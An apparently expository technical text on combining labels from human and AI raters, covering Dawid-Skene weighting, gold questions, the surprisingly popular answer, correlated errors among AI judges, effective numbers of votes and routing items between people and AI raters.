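If the algorithm starts from these scores instead of majority labels, the two experts (capped at 99%) have a combined weight of 9.2 on each disputed pair, compared with 1.2 for the three generalists. The algorithm therefore adopts the experts' labels, and further rounds leave them unchanged. The same 100 pairs thus have two stable solutions, one in which the generalists are nearly perfect and one in which the experts are, and the gold questions determine which one the algorithm reaches.

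*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this approach to combine labels from two AI models, which classified comments in which programmers mentioned using AI. The algorithm started from 400 human labels. An outside reference like this is essential with only two raters, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

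Gold questions measure accuracy only roughly. If an expert answers 85% of 50 questions correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 95%, so their weight could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. A rater who answers only ten questions may get them all right. Their estimated accuracy is then 100%, and the log-odds rule gives their vote infinite weight.

Berend and Kontorovich suggest using $\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as the weight when the estimate $\hat{p}$ is based on few questions. This weight never exceeds one half, but it also limits how far one outstanding expert can outweigh the other raters. A rater who is right 99% of the time would count as much as 3.3 of the generalists above, compared with 7.4 under the log-odds rule. Another common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record, so that ten out of ten becomes 11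 out of 12 and the log-odds weight is 2.4.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, for panels of AI raters, a fixed number of gold labels usually helped more when used to calibrate every rater than when used to pick the best few and drop the rest. This fits the log-odds rule, under which even a rater who is right 65% of the time adds some information. An inaccurate rater does harm mainly when the developer doesn't know how inaccurate the rater is.

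The choice of gold questions matters at least as much as their number. If a developer picks only pairs on which everyone agrees, the three generalists will score 100% and their weakness for fluent answers will stay hidden. The set has to include pairs that might fool raters, in roughly the proportion in which they occur. Experts usually supply the answers, so any mistake they share becomes part of the standard. Gold questions are also easiest to write where the facts are settled, which makes them a poor test of judgment about, say, a research proposal.

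### One accuracy for each topic

Using a single accuracy for each rater can be badly misleading when raters specialise. Suppose 90% of the pairs are about code and 10% about medicine. A programmer is right on 95% of the coding pairs and 55% of the medical ones, while a doctor is right on 60% and 95% respectively. Their overall accuracies are 91% and 63.5%, which give weights of 2.31 and 0.55. When they disagree on a medical pair, the rule picks the programmer's answer, although the doctor is right in 94% of such cases.

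With separate accuracies for each topic, the doctor's weight on medical pairs would be 2.94 and the programmer's 0.20. Gao and Zhou warn more generally that Dawid-Skene is sensitive to errors in its model, while majority voting is more robust. Estimating one accuracy per rater can therefore work less well than weighting all raters equally when a dataset mixes topics.

AI raters also need separate reliability estimates for different questions, since the AI rater that Kumar and colleagues tested agreed closely with experts on some questions and hardly at all on others. Ahn estimates a separate reliability for each quality that raters score, such as coherence or relevance.

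Finer categories leave less data for each estimate. Fifty gold questions spread over ten topics give only five per topic, which is hardly enough to tell a good rater from a bad one. A sensible compromise is to pull each topic's estimate towards the rater's overall accuracy, more strongly when the topic has fewer questions. Ahn does something related, using scores on one quality to inform the estimates for other qualities. On summaries and chat replies, this improved the correlation with human ratings by 0.004 to 0.011.

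Difficulty also varies within a topic. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene in which the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\alpha_m\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. Ignoring difficulty leads to overconfidence. Suppose all raters get the same 70% of items right and guess between two labels on the other 30%. Each rater is then right 85% of the time. If two of them agree, the log-odds rule gives their answer a 97% chance of being right, but the true figure is 91%, because they guess on the same items.

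### The surprisingly popular answer

Gold questions reveal a shared mistake only if someone already knows the answers to some similar questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that works on a single question with no answer key. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

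One example is the question "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, yes or no?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can also guess that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority, while those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

Prelec and colleagues turn this into a small model. Everyone knows that if Philadelphia were the capital, 20 people in 21 would say yes, and that if it weren't, two in three would. Before consulting their own memory, they put the odds at 7 to 5 that it is. Someone whose memory says yes then raises the probability to

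$$\frac{\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{7}{12}}{\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{7}{12} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{12}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and predicts that the share of yes votes will be $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{20}{21} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{6}{7}$, or 86%. By the same reasoning, someone who votes no is 5/6 confident and predicts a yes share of 71%. The actual share is 67%, below both predictions, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

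The second column of the table gives the same calculation for the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority answers correctly.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
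| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions provide the information needed to tell the questions apart.

On the election question, a political scientist who notices that the fluent answer gives the wrong number of electors can also see that it will fool many people. If 70% of raters chose the fluent answer but predicted on average that 85% would, the honest answer would be surprisingly popular, because 30% chose it when the average prediction was 15%.

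Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on the capitals. The artworks show how it helps when one answer is rare. Art professionals had, on average, a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Dangerous chatbot responses are also rare, so a panel of raters might overlook them in the same way.

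The method helped least on the general knowledge questions, where it reduced errors by only 14%. These were the only questions given to MTurk workers. The average prediction was close to an even split on 81% of them, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the predictions gave the method little information to use. The questions may have been harder to predict, or the workers may have put less effort into predicting.

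The method also needs many raters per question. With three raters, the share of votes for A can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare with a prediction of 81%. At a dollar per label, 30 raters would cost $30 per pair, which is too much for a whole training set but affordable for a few hundred pairs on which a developer suspects a common mistake. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that extending the method directly to rankings would require each person to predict how often every possible ordering will occur, which means 24 predictions for four responses.

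### When raters gain by agreeing

Paying raters for agreeing with others undermines the methods above, because it gives an informed minority a reason to vote with the majority. Developers often want to reward careful raters, and this is the obvious way to do it without an answer key. In the Philadelphia example, someone who knows the right answer expects 71% of people to vote yes. If pay depends on matching another rater, a yes vote earns the pay 71% of the time and an honest no vote 29% of the time.

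Once they do, the votes are unanimous, and Dawid-Skene will estimate that the raters are nearly perfect. The surprisingly popular rule fails too, because support for "no" no longer exceeds predictions. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the rule as designed for people who don't answer strategically. Raters might also misreport their predictions. Someone who wanted "yes" to win could predict that few people would choose it, which would make its actual support look surprising.

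Prelec and colleagues recommend a different payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, when manipulation is a concern. It pays people for accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, if everyone answers honestly, "no" scores about 0.6 and "yes" about −0.2, so the informed minority earns more by telling the truth. The rule is harder to explain than a bonus for agreement, and raters who don't understand it may not respond as intended. If the developer has enough gold questions, paying for performance on them is simpler.

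### Using AI raters' agreement as a substitute for predictions

An AI rater can also predict how people will vote, but may do so poorly. The one Zhang and colleagues tested was just as decisive when people were divided as when they agreed, which suggests that it wasn't sensitive to how they would split. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the task too hard tend to predict an even split, which moves the result closer to majority opinion. In the Philadelphia example, the rule would revert to the wrong answer if more than about 46% of the predictions were 50:50 guesses. An AI rater that confidently predicted that everyone would agree with it could do more damage, since it would err in the same direction on every similar question.

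*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI raters' answers are related instead of asking each rater to predict the others' answers. Labels from language models are cheap, so a developer can have several models answer thousands of questions and record how often each pair agrees. The developer can then measure how the other models answer when a given model chooses A. Ai and colleagues call this second-order information.

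Agreement rates alone can reveal accuracy if errors are independent. When there are two possible answers, raters with accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$ agree at a rate $a_{ij} = x_i x_j + (1-x_i)(1-x_j)$, which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2x_i - 1)(2x_j - 1)$$

Suppose rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 74% of pairs and with rater 3 on 66%, while raters 2 and 3 agree on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2x_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time, assuming all three raters beat chance. Raters 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. One of the methods that Ai and colleagues propose fits accuracies to the observed agreement in this way, then applies the log-odds rule.

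Ai and colleagues also adapted the surprisingly popular rule, after finding that the original does worse than majority voting in their setting. The original corrects for a misconception that most of the crowd shares. If the raters are mostly right and err independently, there is no such misconception, and the rule penalises an answer for having predictable support. The adapted rule reverses the adjustment by subtracting the support that would have been predicted if the other raters had given a different answer, instead of the support that their actual answers predict.

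They illustrate this with four raters, two of whom are always right and two of whom guess. A quarter of the time, both guessers choose the wrong answer and the vote is tied. Majority voting then chooses at random, and the original rule picks the wrong answer. The inverse rule picks the right one because the two accurate raters always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other rater only half the time. Majority voting is right 87.5% of the time, the original rule 75% and the inverse rule 100%.

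Ai and colleagues tested the methods on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and predictions of whether women enrolled in an Indian maternal health programme would listen to its next phone message. The raters were four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, all much weaker than current models.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | Health messages |
|---|---|---|---|
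| Majority voting | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Log-odds weights from agreement rates | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The gain over majority voting on preference pairs was 1.45 percentage points, and over Dawid-Skene about half a point. These gains are small, but estimating the accuracies took only about ten seconds on a laptop. On MMLU, the best single model still beat every combination, although a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was. UltraFeedback's own labels came from GPT-4, so its column measures agreement with another AI rater, not with people.

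Weights helped more when the models differed more. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4o and a smaller version of Phi-4 was used, majority voting scored 65.11% on UltraFeedback and log-odds weighting scored 69.00%. This result fits Ahn's analysis, and the setup is closer to that of a developer who combines strong and weak raters.

Shared mistakes remained a problem. Ai and colleagues picked out 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.23% of them. Log-odds weights raised this to 24.79%, about the same as random guessing among four options.

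Adding more models didn't solve this. When Ai and colleagues used eight models from the same four families, the weighted vote scored 72.44% on UltraFeedback, down from 73.66% with only the four stronger models. With the right weights, extra votes can't make the best guess worse, because they can be given zero weight. Either the estimated accuracies were wrong, or the additional models repeated errors that the rule counted as independent evidence.

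## Why agreement among similar raters counts for less

Majority voting and log-odds weighting both treat every extra vote as independent evidence. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, that each voter has the same chance $p$ of being right, and that the voters err independently. If $p$ is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter is the best jury.

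Adding two voters to a jury with an odd number of members changes the verdict only if the jury had split by a single vote and both new voters side with the minority. The change corrects a wrong verdict or overturns a right one in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that each voter is right. If voters are right 70% of the time, the new pair corrects seven wrong verdicts for every three right ones it overturns.

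This ratio depends on the voters being independent. If a misleading question led a jury to the wrong answer, new voters who are misled in the same way will rarely correct it. On the election question, ten more generalists who judge by fluency would add ten votes for the answer with the wrong numbers, without adding any evidence about the Electoral College.

### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two raters' errors measures how much they tend to get the same items wrong. It is calculated from two lists, one per rater, with a 1 for each item the rater got wrong and a 0 for each item the rater got right. Two raters who are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% of them if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 18.7%, the correlation is 0.39.

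If $k$ raters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of $c$, their effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. If one rater's errors have variance $v$, the average error of $k$ raters has variance $\frac{v}{k}\big(1+(k-1)c\big)$, while the average error of $n$ independent raters has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula.

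| Raters | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 0.39$ | $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

However many raters join, the number can't exceed $1/c$. At a correlation of 0.39, an infinite panel is worth less than three independent raters.

### Nine AI raters, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI raters from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. On the main dataset, MNLI, the raters read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred crowd annotators had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The AI raters' errors had an average correlation of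 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

Kohli also estimated how well the panel would have done if its members had erred independently. The simulation kept each AI rater's error rates on easy, medium and hard items, so it accounted for some items being harder for everyone. SNLI is a similar task with different sentences, AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and RewardBench consists of preference pairs.

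| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of the nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single AI rater | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by just 0.2 percentage points. Asking the AI raters to reason step by step on MNLI slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the effective number of votes, to 1.94.

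All nine AI raters agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of these. Independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. If preference pairs behaved the same way, a reward model should score the winner of a unanimous vote about 2.3 higher than the loser, not 6.9 or more.

### Wrong according to whom?

On MNLI, an answer counts as an error if it differs from the majority answer of 100 generalists. On the 51 items that all nine AI raters got wrong, an average of 35% of the generalists had chosen the AI panel's answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

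Experts might also have marked the answers differently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI rater's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers'. An effective number of votes calculated using crowdworkers' ratings as the reference may therefore not hold when experts' ratings are used instead.

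Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The nine AI raters were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and they did no better on RewardBench, whose answers don't come from a crowd vote.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same item count as 5.79 independent votes for MNLI (about 5.5 for nine labels), 4.78 for SNLI and 4.03 for AlphaNLI. This suggests that people err more independently than AI models do, but the comparison favours people because the majority of the same annotators defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's overall split, as if annotators were interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to err together.

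A larger panel didn't help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 AI raters on the same three language tasks and found that they were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. When the goal was instead to reproduce how the 100 annotators split, the 32 AI raters did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels, so a developer who wants to preserve diverging preferences could do better by asking four people.

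### Which raters err together

Raters from different companies share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they still share many. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, seven AI models, each run with three prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "this laptop stand is silver". The errors of these 21 configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they are worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models from different families.

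Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same AI rater. For the smallest model tested, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The table puts these results in order, along with Kohli's figures for MNLI. The tasks differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

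| Five AI raters that are... | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model asked repeatedly | 0.66–0.97 | 1.0–1.4 |
| The same model with different prompts | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Different models from one company | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Models from different companies | 0.34–0.39 | 2.0–2.1 |

On the election question, the honest answer won 33 to 3 when all 32 votes from one AI rater were counted. With correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between them, those 32 votes count as only 1.0 to 1.5 independent votes, so the AI rater should count for little more than one person of the same accuracy.

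Choosing the most accurate models can increase the overlap in raters' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after accounting for how often accurate models agree because they are right. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60, though they come from rival companies.

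Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate AI raters and looked for better panels by replacing up to two of them. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but they made the panels 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate because the models they replaced had been largely redundant. Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, so luck may account for some of the gain.

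Adding a person to a group of AI raters may help more than adding another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic legal evidence among 999 images. The correlation between two AI raters' correctness was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between an AI rater's and people's. If the typical correlations are 0.75 and 0.30, the four AI raters are worth 1.23 independent votes. Adding a fifth would raise this to 1.25, and adding an equally accurate person instead would raise it to 1.52.

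### Five AI raters against two experts

Suppose five AI raters prefer response A and two experts prefer response B. Each AI rater is right 80% of the time and each expert 85%. If all seven err independently, the AI raters' log-odds weights add up to 6.93 and the experts' to 3.47. A leads by 3.46, which gives it a 97% chance of being better.

If the five AI raters' errors correlate as strongly as those of Kohli's panel, the five count as 1.95 votes and their combined weight falls to 2.70. B then leads by 0.77 and has about a 68% chance of being better, so the label changes to B even though the votes are the same.

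Multiplying the weights by the effective number of votes is only an approximation, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability of a particular set of votes. Yang, Hou and Yang used a more exact method, the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the AI raters' chance of being right varies from item to item and follows a beta distribution. The distribution's mean is the raters' accuracy, and its spread depends on the correlation between their errors. On two datasets, the model predicted the accuracy of repeated votes with typical errors of 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 points when assuming independence.

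In the example, the beta-binomial model multiplies the odds on A by 4 for the first AI vote for A, by 1.71 for the second, 1.40 for the third, 1.28 for the fourth and 1.22 for the fifth. Together the five votes multiply the odds by 15, almost the same as under the approximation. The two methods differ more when the AI raters disagree. If four choose A and one chooses B, the approximation multiplies the odds on A by 5.1 and the beta-binomial model by 3.1.

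Even the beta-binomial model may misrepresent how the errors arise. Suppose that 9% of pairs fool every AI rater, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, and that the AI raters err independently on the rest. Their accuracy is still 80% and the correlation still about 0.4, but five unanimous votes now multiply the odds on A by only 5.3, and B has an 86% chance of being better. If 20 such AI raters all chose A, A would probably be the worse response even before the experts voted. At least one of the 20 would almost certainly have made a mistake on an ordinary pair, so their agreement suggests that this pair is one of the 9% that fool them all.

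Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method that continues to allow for two explanations as votes arrive: the label is right, or it is wrong but the raters favour it because of a bias they share.

The 68% figure also assumes that the two experts err independently. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.28, A comes out ahead again under the approximation. Experts who trained in the same school of thought could easily exceed that correlation, so a developer needs to estimate it for both groups.

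### When an uncertain AI rater is sure to help

If a developer knows an AI rater's exact accuracy and how its errors relate to an expert's, any new information the rater provides can improve the combined estimate. But a developer who has just switched to a new model may know only that its scores are somewhat related to quality. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when an AI rater is sure to help despite this uncertainty.

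Let $H$ be the expert's score and $Q$ the true quality. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI rater's score and quality, and $\gamma$ the highest plausible covariance between the two raters' errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, giving some positive weight to the AI rater is certain to reduce the expected squared error if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H \mid Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}$$

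The fraction is the share of variation in the expert's scores that comes from error. If the two raters' errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, any AI rater with a guaranteed positive link to quality passes the test. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI rater has to be better, or the expert worse, for the AI rater to pass.

Suppose the expert's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and 0.6 with the AI rater's scores. The developer can easily measure the second figure by having both score the same responses. The condition then requires the AI rater's correlation with quality to be above $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, the value it would have if the AI rater's scores were just the expert's scores plus noise. If the developer is confident that the AI rater's correlation with quality is at least 0.55, a small weight on the AI rater is sure to help. If it could be as low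 as 0.4, any positive weight could do harm. If the expert's correlation with quality were only 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.30.

Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models in two sets of forecasts. The correlation between their errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, which asks about future events, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the ForecastBench correlation probably comes from how error is measured, because two forecasters who both say 50% before a coin flip make the same error whatever they know. The correlation for the experiments is a better guide to ratings, though predicting an experiment's results still differs from judging a response.

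Prompting the models to think differently from people seldom removed the correlation. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, when the prompt asked for contrarian predictions about the social science experiments. In that case, combining the AI and human predictions reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone.

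### Are panels still worth using?

In earlier research, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large one across six datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average AI rater, which is easier to beat than the best. In Kohli's own MNLI data, the nine AI raters averaged 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% clearly improved on a member picked at random. For a developer without gold labels, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad AI rater.

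A panel can also beat its best member. The 21 configurations tested by Scarinci and colleagues were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. The effective number of votes therefore doesn't determine how much a panel will gain. An expert who audited 100 of the panel's unanimous verdicts found none wrong. However, the scoring favoured the majority vote, because 89% of the reference labels had counted as correct when the panel agreed with them. The expert audited 400 of these labels and rejected 12.

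Agreement is more convincing when there are many ways to be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to none of 530 mathematics problems and at most 6 of 198 difficult science questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. When answers are numbers, two models that make independent mistakes will rarely give the same wrong number. But a preference pair has only one wrong answer, so any two mistaken raters agree.

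Raters can also choose the same wrong answer when the options are fixed. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

### Correcting for shared causes of error

Kohli also tested whether better weights could make up for the correlation between raters. Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent raters. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene's accuracy was 70.7%, lower than the majority vote's. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

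Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the problem is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best AI rater would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, although identifying that rater requires gold labels. Weighting can even cancel correlated errors. Suppose two AI raters both reward length, the second twice as strongly, so that their scores are $X = q + f$ and $Y = q + 2f$, where $q is quality and $f$ is the effect of length on the first rater's score. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula counts them as a single vote, but the weighted combination $2X - Y = q$ removes the bias completely.

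This works only because the AI raters are biased by different amounts. If both scores were $q + f$, no combination could separate quality from length. Subtracting scores also magnifies random errors. If each score contained independent noise, the noise variance in $2X - Y$ would be five times that of a single score.

CARE, a method that Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE*, looks for such differences without gold labels. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, works in four steps:

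1. Calculate how the AI raters' scores vary together.
2. Separate links between particular AI raters from hidden factors that affect many of them at once.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality and treat the others as shared biases.
4. Weight each AI rater by how strongly its scores reflect the quality factor.

The third step is the most likely to go wrong. By default, CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the factor that moves the scores most. If length moves them more, CARE-SVD will reward length, so Zhao and colleagues also allow a small set of human-rated responses to be used to identify the quality factor. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles preferences and yes-or-no labels by dividing the AI raters into three groups with no direct links between them and examining how the groups' answers vary together.

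The headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback scores compared with a majority vote, or 9% compared with a plain average. The table shows accuracy on five sets of preference pairs, with 11 to 20 fairly small models as raters. The third column gives the best of the seven methods tested that don't model shared biases.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best of the seven | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
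|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all five datasets and every older method on four of them. Dawid-Skene did about 15 points worse than the majority vote on the two PKU datasets, perhaps because many of the AI raters shared a mistake. But CARE-SVD performed close to chance on SHP, where CARE-Tensor did best. A developer would therefore still need some pairs with known answers to check that the chosen version of CARE had identified quality rather than a shared bias.

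## Deciding which items go to people and which to AI raters

Combining votes takes several raters per item, and many items don't need them. If an AI rater is almost certainly right about a preference pair, adding human labels mostly adds cost. Routing means choosing which pool rates each item, so that people work on the items where they improve the labels most.

Let $p_A$ be the chance that the AI rater labels an item correctly and $p_H$ the chance that people do. Let $c_A$ and $c_H$ be the prices of their labels, and $V$ the amount by which a right label is worth more than a wrong one. The item should go to people when

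$$V\,(p_H - p_A) > c_H - c_A$$

Suppose an AI label costs almost nothing and has a 60% chance of being right. If five generalists at $1 each raise that chance to 70%, each additional right label costs $50. If an expert who charges $100 raises it to 90%, each additional right label costs about $330. Few developers could estimate $V$, but those with a fixed budget don't need to. They can rank items by expected gain per dollar and send them to people in that order until the budget is spent.

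The harder problem is that nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_H$ for a particular item. Most routing methods use the AI rater's confidence as a stand-in and send people the items where it falls below some threshold. This works only if the AI rater's confidence tracks its accuracy, so that its mistakes are concentrated below the threshold. People's accuracy must also drop less than the AI rater's on those items, because sending people an item that is equally hard for everyone achieves nothing.

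### Routing in the fact-checking experiment

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI rater's verdict on a sentence when more than 62% of its repeated verdicts agreed. They used the human raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, more often than the AI rater or the human raters alone.

| | 1,638 confident sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | All 1,918 |
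|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 92.4% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People's majority vote | 82.2% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 92.4% (AI) | 71.3% (people) | 89.3% |

The figures for the confident sentences follow from the other two columns. The AI rater got about 1,513 of the confident sentences right and people got about 200 of the low-confidence ones right, for a total of 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. The AI rater's accuracy was 32 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than on the confident ones, while people's was only 11 points lower.

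Adding human ratings produced about 30 more correct labels than using the AI rater alone. People gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, or about 1,540 for the 280 sentences. Participants averaged 25 ratings an hour, so each additional correct label took about two hours of paid work. Sending every sentence to people would have cost nearly seven times as much and produced worse labels than the AI rater alone.

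Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But routing beat the AI rater at a range of thresholds below 74%, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The appendix gives the people's majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but even the higher figure would be below the AI rater's on the sentences it was confident about. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and a stronger rater would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

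### When confidence is a poor guide

Jain also led two broader follow-ups, in which routing barely helped. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions about science, long documents and deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI rater. Routing scored 69.3% and the AI rater alone 68.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the AI rater's confidence, which was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers. People also did worse than the AI rater on the items where it was least confident. Working alone, they were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI rater.

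The largest test is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), with 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a routing rule that always picked the right source would score 78.0%. Yet across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

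Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5% of the items, so sending any of these to people lowers accuracy. Compared with using Sonnet alone, a router gains 2.5 points if it sends people half of the items only they get right and a quarter of the items only Sonnet gets right. The gain disappears if that quarter rises to 41%. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one in 73% of comparisons.

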